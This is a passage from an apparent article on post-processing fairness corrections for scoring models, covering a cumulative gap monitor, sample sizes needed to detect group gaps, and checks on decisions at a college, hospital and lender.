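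*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* also proposes a monitor for corrected models. Each period, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 would trigger an alert in the third period. In simulations of the 21 combinations, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1, and five more after the simulated shift began. The shift sizes were chosen for the simulations, so the results test the monitor but don't estimate how often corrections fail in use.

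### Checks that need only scores, groups and outcomes

An institution can first compare groups at the same score on a second outcome that is closer to what it cares about. A hospital can use chronic conditions, and a college can use grades or count transfers separately. If people with equal scores differ by group on the second outcome, equalizing decisions based on the first outcome may make matters worse. The institution should also determine which decision helps people, and use this evidence rather than group size to identify the group that needs a correction.

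The institution then needs to know whether it has enough people to measure a gap. When rates are near 50%, distinguishing a gap of 5 percentage points from chance at two standard errors takes about 800 people in each group. For true positive rates, all 800 must have the outcome. The Ontario college would need centuries to collect that many students of unknown gender, so it would do better to have advisors review those students individually.

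An institution testing a correction on later cases can compare its current decisions with those at the new cutoff, first without the fairness requirement and then with it. Within each group, it should count the changed decisions separately for people who had the outcome and people who did not. It should also check that staff can handle the new caseload. In Ontario, such a count would have shown that most of the students whom two of the corrections removed from the lists did not finish.

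Once the correction is in use, the institution can compare positive-decision rates every month, since calculating them doesn't require outcomes. It can compare error rates only after outcomes are known. If the scores suddenly shift while the applicants stay much the same, the vendor may have retrained the model, and the institution should fit the correction again.

An institution never observes some outcomes because its own decisions prevent them. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't measure its true positive rate from its own loans. It could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and track whether they repay, though this would lead to some extra defaults. A college can't observe whether a student who received help would have finished without it, so it should at least record who received help.
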